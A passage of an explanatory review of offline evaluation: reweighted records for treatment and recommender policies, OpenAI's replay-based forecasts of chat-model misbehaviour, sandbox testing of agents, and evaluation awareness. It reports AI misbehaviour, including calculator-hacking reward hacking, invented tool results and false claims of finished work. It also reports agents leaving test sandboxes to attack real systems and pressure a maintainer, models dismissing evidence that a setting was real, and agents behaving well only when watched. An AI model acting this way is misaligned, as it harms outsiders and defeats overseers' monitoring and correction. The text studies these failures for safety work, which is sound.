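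Overall, the system's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.61. Among patients whose viable treatments varied widely, the recommendations scored 1.43 points lower, with an interval from −4.21 to 1.83. The records were therefore not enough to tell whether the system or the doctors did better for these patients, but the system's advantage was significantly smaller there than in other cases.

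The researchers then asked 228 critical-care physicians to treat patients in difficult written cases for which experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw the system's single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for physicians without advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal choice 31.8 percent of the time, but physicians often changed a poor recommendation to a better one with a similar dose.

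The estimate from records assumes that doctors follow every recommendation. If doctors can change the advice, testers need to evaluate the doctors and the software together, and records made without the software cannot show how doctors will respond to it.

### A recommender compared with a live test

Product recommendation looks easier. An episode can be a single step, the reward may be a click a few seconds later, and the company's software can record the probability with which it chose each recommendation. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compares estimates from records at the advertising company Criteo with live A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new system and usually take several weeks.

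The number of possible actions makes this difficult. A system that chooses six products out of 100 and puts them in order has about 858 billion possible rankings. The new system may strongly prefer rankings that the old one almost never showed, so a few records can have enormous weights. Testers can limit each weight to a maximum value. This makes the estimate steadier, but it underweights the rankings that the new system shows much more often than the old one, which are the changes the company wants to evaluate.

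For a system that Criteo had tested live, the team looked for a cap on the weights that would let them detect a 1 percent improvement from the records. The estimate was steady enough only with a cap below 100, but the worst-case bias was small enough only with a cap above 10^23. No cap met both requirements, so capped weighting could not reliably show whether the new system was better.

A doubly robust estimate helped little because clicks are so rare. If users click on about one advertisement in 1,000, even a perfect estimate of that probability barely helps predict which advertisement someone will click. Gilotte and colleagues therefore designed estimators that model the bias from capping, and checked them against Criteo's live tests.

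A company can also collect records that are better suited to evaluating a new policy. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix deliberately varies some of the artwork and video previews it shows and records the exact probability of each choice. Netflix then weights these records and uses them as its main way to compare new models before a live test.

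*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) found that live tests can select the worse of two algorithms more often than evaluations from records do. When testers evaluate both algorithms on the same records, some errors affect both and cancel out in the comparison. A live test gives each algorithm different users, so its errors may not cancel out.

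### What records can rule out

Records are most useful for rejecting a bad policy before anyone tries it. If a new policy often chooses a treatment that doctors have given to many similar patients with clearly worse results, developers have good reason to reject it. They can also check whether the records contain enough relevant data to evaluate the policy by counting how many episodes have a substantial weight. Gottesman and colleagues recommend doing this every time, and keeping new policies close to what doctors already do so that more of the records contribute to the estimate.

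Approving a policy is harder, particularly when the failures of concern are rare. Even if all 25 matching patients in the sepsis evaluation had survived, the death rate among similar patients under the new policy could still be as high as about 11 percent, by the zero-failure bound. No matter how many patients the records include, they provide no direct evidence about treatments that no doctor has tried.

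Developers of chat models have an advantage over hospitals here, because they can give a recorded prompt to the new model and read its answer instead of reweighting the old model's answers.

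## Can replayed conversations predict how a chat model will behave?

OpenAI replays recorded conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave, a method the company calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train these models to reason, but the team measured the finished models and did not isolate the effect of this training.

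Developers already test new models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave, but the results poorly predict how the models behave in ordinary use. The share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 percent for GPT-5 to 4.1 percent for GPT-5.1, but the rate of such answers in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

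The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Cut each conversation just after the sampled message, and have the new model write the next reply in a setting as close to production as possible.
3. Audit the new replies with software that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions that tell an automatic grader how to recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
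5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so each kind of request makes up roughly the same share of the test as it does of production traffic. The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses how a real user might respond differently to the new model and change the course of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

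The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It made forecasts for the last three models in 20 categories. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. An earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

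The sample included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The forecasts may not hold for those uses.

### Why the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind

The team studied GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts, categories and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. It kept the same categories, scoring rules and two-week measurement period.

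Nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April, so the team could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit them. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the simpler forecasts they were using for comparison. Both had made deployment simulation look better than it was. They corrected the mistakes and published the scores from before and after the corrections.

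### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

In the most widely reported result, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 percent of comparisons (12 of 13), versus 54 percent (7 of 13) for difficult prompts. The comparisons cover only harmful content, in cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They come from all three forecast releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. On those four, the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts were right twice.

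The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92 percent figure without mentioning that it excluded the nine conduct categories. The team could compare the two methods on only nine of the 20 categories, because the rest had no difficult-prompt tests. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84 percent of the large changes.

Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties. In the extremism category, neither the old model nor the new one gave any unsafe answers to those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Without the ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts were right in seven. When the team included small changes in harmful content, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but by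 a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

### The assumption of no change

A developer also needs to know how common each misbehaviour will be. Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so if the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Across the three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

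Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the paper's category-by-category rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with production, while GPT-5.2's old rates, used unchanged as forecasts, had a correlation of about 0.87.

The team had registered a stricter test of whether the simulation could beat this assumption of no change. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour the probability p, and graders then find it in k of n production replies, the forecast's score is

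−[k × ln p + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] / n

A lower score is better because it means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, so it does not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better than assuming no change.

A few categories largely decided this result (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

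| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misreporting of tools would roughly triple, but it also predicted a large drop in made-up facts, which instead became more common. The score gives most weight to common behaviours, so these two categories nearly cancelled each other out. With made-up facts excluded, the simulation would have had the better average.

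Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made it hard for the simulation to predict better than the old rates did. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't tell when to trust the simulation over the old rates.

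The team also used the difficult-prompt results to forecast production rates, based on how test results related to production rates for three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this as confirmation, because it corrected the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The evidence from forecasts made before the release was weaker, with p = 0.13 when the simulation was compared with the difficult prompts and p = 0.64 when it was compared with a forecast of no change.

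### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a new form of reward hacking. It was the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1, and the only significant new one OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases.

Looking back, the team found that its automated audit would have caught the behaviour before release. GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour when it answered the old requests, so the old conversations did not need to contain any examples of it. A set of test questions written to catch known problems might never have prompted it. Still, this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues describe it as limited evidence that the audit can find new problems.

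They also audited production conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculated that about 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out any new kind that occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds. It also assumes that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times, but nobody has shown that it is that reliable.

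The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. An audit can succeed by finding a few examples of a behaviour, but an accurate forecast also requires the behaviour to be as frequent in simulation as in production. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far developers can rely on the method in its current form.

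### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from production, or because users ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and P its rate in production. Then

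F / P = (F / S) × (S / P)

F and S come from the same test environment but different conversations, so F/S measures the effect of changed user traffic. S and P come from the same model and the same kind of traffic, so S/P measures how faithful the environment is. The two errors can cancel, making the forecast exactly right by luck. This would happen if the old conversations provoked a misbehaviour twice as often as the new ones but the test environment halved every rate.

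The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a mismatch, which it has since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will do.

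User traffic still affects how often a model misbehaves. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one release to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so user traffic may not explain all the variation. The team had sampled conversations from long periods to cover a wide range of uses, but now thinks the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

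### Can a model recognise a replay?

Conversations from real users should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by giving complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also used automatic monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for any thinking about how others would grade or oversee it.

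| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Standard tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76% |

The standard tests included maths competition problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The model seems to have recognised most of them from obvious features of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

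These results do not show that all other tests are easy to recognise, and OpenAI says many of its evaluations also use production conversations and do not have this problem. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed conversations it had originally taken part in, but when a developer forecasts a new model's behaviour, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new one might notice the difference. Whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is a separate question.

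### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and online services that have changed since the original conversation. If the developer connects an unreleased agent to live systems to make the test realistic, the agent may delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They gave it four kinds of help:

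- The original conversation, so that it can return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in a closed-off environment where it can run commands that need no outside access.
- A searchable collection of commands and responses from other conversations.
- Access to online services that lets it read information but not change it.

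The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent used GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 replayed the final part of each task with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then shown the beginning of a task with both the real and the simulated ending, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation ran without the extra help, and 49.5 percent of the time when it ran with all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

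A different judge might find clues this one missed, because the team had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, although it also improved the judge along the way. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next release, GPT-5.6 Sol served as both agent and judge, and the simulated version won only 42 percent of comparisons. The team had also used only tasks whose complete code it could recover, so the result may not extend to work that is harder to reconstruct.

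Replayed and original endings can look equally realistic even if one kind contains fewer failures, so their failure rates need a separate check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its misbehaviour rates were close to the original ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about" within the margin of error.

### Forecasts at later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method. For GPT-5.5, it estimated rates of disallowed content by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the two simulated rates. The comparison removes any error in the environment that affects both models equally.

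The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but a rise in sexual content from about 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. It also predicted that the model would misrepresent unfinished work about 30 percent less often. OpenAI did not adjust for the number of categories it tested, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance.

No calculator hacking appeared in that simulation, but the earlier version had badly underestimated it, so production data would be better evidence that the behaviour had gone. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median difference from production was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This check is useful because a developer can run it before releasing the new model, but it measures only the environment, not how users will respond to that model.

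OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. If each improvement to the method prevents developers from checking the last forecast, they will not learn how accurate their forecasts were. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future reports.

OpenAI at least partly checked the coding forecasts by monitoring employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation had suggested that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size in employees' use. But some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on an older model's records. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6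 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

### Can outsiders check the forecasts?

OpenAI designed the method, ran the study and graded the results. It registered its predictions in advance and published corrections that weakened its case, which makes the study more credible than a typical company report. But outsiders cannot repeat the main comparison because the conversations are private. The Decoder and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describe the method and OpenAI's findings without testing them.

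Public conversations can partly substitute for private ones. Between 2023 and 2024, researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, which they released as a dataset called WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the forecasts used recent private conversations. About 64 percent of the time, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50 percent.

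Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders could not see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These results cover ordinary chat with OpenAI's models. WildChat's conversations also came from users of earlier OpenAI models, so they may work less well for testing other companies' models. An outside tester would still need access to a model before release to make a forecast, and production data to check the forecast.

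### What a replay can miss

The same graders measure the forecast and the outcome. If they miss the same share of cases both times, the forecast can match production perfectly while both figures are too low. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. OpenAI says its grader for made-up facts, the category with the most serious error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, is less precise than the others.

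Graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise some kinds of deception. For example, they count a false statement as a made-up fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. If future models reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions, the measured rate of deception could fall while the behaviour stays just as common.

Replayed conversations mostly miss rare failures, as any random sample does. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as testers do with importance weighting in simulators.

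Replaying more conversations would not help with failures that depend on something new in the product. If a release lets a model control a user's computer for the first time, the old conversations will contain few of the tasks that people will give it. Williams and colleagues therefore caution that their results, which come from fairly similar models, are not evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

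## How are tool-using agents tried out in a sandbox, and can the trial itself do harm?

Old conversations contain few examples of an agent's new abilities, so developers test those abilities in a sandbox with copied files and invented accounts. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations from several test environments that were less closed than their operators believed, and from one that was open by design.

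### A trial from start to finish

Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, describe a sandbox that Uber built and tried out on a customer-support agent. The same system can train an agent by reinforcement learning, because the grades can serve as rewards. A trial has five steps:

1. Testers write a task, such as resolving a complaint about a faulty product, and fill a mock database with customers, orders and company policies. They deliberately include missing data, ambiguous replies and tools that fail.
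2. The software starts a fresh, isolated copy of the environment for each run, so nothing left over from one run can affect the next.
3. The agent works with imitation tools. Some let it look up an order, a past message or a policy. Others change the database by issuing a refund, ordering a replacement or locking an account.
4. The software logs every tool call, every change to the database and every call to the language model.
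5. Graders check both the outcome and the agent's conduct.

A program grades the outcome by comparing the final state of the database with a correct answer that testers prepared in advance. This check doesn't cover what the agent told the customer or how it reached the result, so an agent passes if it issues the right refund but also promises a second one that company policy forbids. A conduct check can catch the false promise by comparing the agent's statements with the information its tools returned. Other conduct checks look for forbidden entries, or count the records before and after the run to find any that the agent should not have created.

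Arora and colleagues report that when the reward depended only on the outcome, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40 percent of rewarded episodes. They do not explain how they measured this, so the figure is hard to interpret. If it is even roughly right, training on outcomes alone would often reinforce misleading answers.

Testers have to examine how an agent reached its result in tests of ability too, because an agent that cheats may get full marks for the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

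An agent can also learn more from a sandbox than its operators intend. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, staff placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and took steps to limit what it could learn. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This is one reason to use invented accounts rather than copies of real ones.

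### Real software or invented replies

Testers have to choose what responds to the agent's commands, and one option is real software running in a closed network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a company that does sensitive research. The agent must gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI gave the network strong protections and did not deliberately leave a way in, so nobody knew beforehand whether an agent could succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

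The test needed real software because, if a language model had written the network's replies, its guesses would have determined whether each attack worked. But a network like this takes specialist work to build and still leaves out a lot. Zero Energy had no real users, cloud services or security staff to respond to an attack. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well inside the test's virtual machines.

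The other option is to have a language model invent the tools' replies, a method that goes back to ToolEmu in 2023. The tester describes each tool in words, including the inputs it accepts and the errors it can return. When the agent calls a tool, the emulating model reads the description and the episode so far, then writes a plausible reply. Another model can read the finished record and grade how risky the agent's actions were. Because no real tool runs, a tester can give an agent simulated control of a bank account or a building's door locks without having to construct either system.

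The emulator can make mistakes that real software would not. It may respond as if a file the agent deleted still exists, or report that a dangerous command succeeded when a real system would have rejected it. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether each failure could happen with real tools. If an agent fails in 20 percent of emulated trials and reviewers consider 70 percent of those failures realistic, the rate of realistic failures is 14 percent. This review removes false alarms, but it misses failures that never appeared because the emulator gave the agent an unrealistically convenient reply.

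Access to real records can make a simulated tool's replies more convincing, as it did for OpenAI's simulated coding tools, but the replies may still be wrong.

Uber's mock database is a compromise between the two options. An ordinary program tracks every refund and order, so the replies stay consistent, but the agent can encounter only the tools and errors that engineers wrote.

### An attack that stayed in the simulation

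In September 2026 AISI reported that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release by giving it a security task in a fully simulated environment. The test revealed harmful conduct without affecting a live system. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

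AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the separate filters that should block this kind of activity. It measured the 29.2 percent without one of the model's main safeguards and on a task it chose, so the figure is not an estimate of the failure probability in production.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person might have refused, so the automated reply may have raised the measured rate of attacks. But an agent working alone overnight could easily receive a similar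 reply in real use.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that nothing was real.

### Tests that reached real systems

Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation that the company had meant to be isolated, and had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach in July, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions and that the campaign touched four accounts on four outside services.

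Anthropic's agents did not have to break out, because their environment was connected to the internet by mistake. They were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but an error in an environment built by an outside partner had left it open. Anthropic has found four incidents:

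- Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity partners, published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
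- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic learned of these attacks only by searching its records afterwards. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and disclosed them in July. That search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which happened in January, in August while gathering records for METR, a research organisation that agreed to investigate independently. According to SC Media, two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached after the first search had not noticed anything until it told them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement-learning environments, and found no other incident as serious.

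Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss good evidence that they were not when that evidence stood in the way of the task. The company looked for a cause in its training and found examples of this biased reasoning in reinforcement-learning runs. The examples did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

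The same kind of mistake affected OpenAI. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that a fictional target in tests run by the security company Irregular happened to share its name with a real website, and that a model exploited the site and used login details it had found there. Irregular later found that one fault in a single test scenario had caused the incidents its customers had disclosed, so one error by an outside tester can affect all the developers that use it.

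AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It isolated the agents from its own systems and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

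In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. The activity began on 25 July, and three days later AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

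Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not finish without going beyond the task's scope. The agents also had no instructions about how they could use the internet. AISI thinks both problems contributed, but in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had the information to solve the task properly. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing classifiers. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

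### What does a live connection reveal?

A connected test can show how an agent treats real people and services that no engineer thought to simulate, but it also puts those people at risk without their consent. For example, the maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code was the last safeguard but did not know about the experiment.

Later experiments suggest that a closed test could have revealed the same behaviour, which would weaken the case for taking that risk. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic also replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the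 attack in 83 percent of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

By then, however, the testers knew what to look for. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Testers can now reproduce both conditions offline, but a live connection may still expose agents to other situations that nobody has thought of. AISI says that finding failures never seen in earlier models is an urgent and unsolved problem.

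Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether models attacked in simulations only because they believed that nobody could get hurt, which would make simulated attacks weak evidence. In simulated versions of the AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

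### Have the changes made testing safer?

Despite OpenAI's first attempt to secure its environments and a two-week training pause in August, an internal research model gained limited access to the live internet during a training run in September. OpenAI paused again and resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a report by the technology site Lowyat.NET.

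According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It limits what each model can do inside its sandbox, separates the sandbox from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. Models that need web pages during training use a large stored collection, which preserves some realism without exposing outside websites to the models. OpenAI also monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

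OpenAI checks the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Lowyat.NET reports that such exercises uncovered several weaknesses. Others may remain and, as with KataGo's defences, a sandbox that holds against known attacks may still fail against a new one.

Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it wrongly classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Anthropic ran these tests on attacks it already knew about, so they provide less evidence about unfamiliar ones. The company has also set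 requirements that outside testers must meet before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Better records would help developers find out what went wrong in past tests. The SC Media column recommends that testing contracts cover the underlying infrastructure, so that a customer can learn months later whether a faulty setup affected its runs. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

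AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations. AISI resumed most testing around the beginning of October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

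The Zero Energy trials show why a disconnected network is useful even when testers are careful. In another setup error, AISI gave the models more access to the fictional company's internal systems than it intended. This made the test easier, but AISI ran every trial with the internet off, so the extra access led only to other simulated machines.

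## Does an agent behave the same way when it is being tested?

A test is a good guide to production only if the agent behaves the same way in both. AISI had doubts about this when it interpreted GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. Discussions of it often run together three claims that need different evidence:

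- Recognition: the model can tell a test from real use. Researchers can show it examples of both and ask which is which. They can also look for a difference in its activations, the numbers that its neural network computes as it reads.
- Statement: the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a test. Researchers count such remarks, usually with another model as the judge.
- Changed behaviour: the model acts differently because it recognised a test. To show this, researchers have to change what the model recognises while keeping the task the same. It is not enough that models behave better when they mention tests, because the most obvious tests may also be the ones where the right action is most obvious.

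### The absent supervisor

An agent can learn to behave differently under observation without any concept of a test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a small puzzle. The agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The short route crosses a forbidden tile. In a random half of the episodes, a supervisor is present and the agent loses 30 points if it steps on the tile; in the other half, there is no penalty for doing so. The agent can observe whether the supervisor is there.

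*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the puzzle, gives the return for each route:

| Route | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Short, across the tile | 17 | 47 |
| Long, around the tile | 41 | 41 |

Always taking the long route earns 41 on average, and always taking the short one earns 32. An agent that takes the long route only when the supervisor is present earns (41 + 47) / 2 = 44, so training for the highest return favours this policy. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent on the puzzle, and both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. A tester who acted as the supervisor in every trial would see the agents take only the long route.

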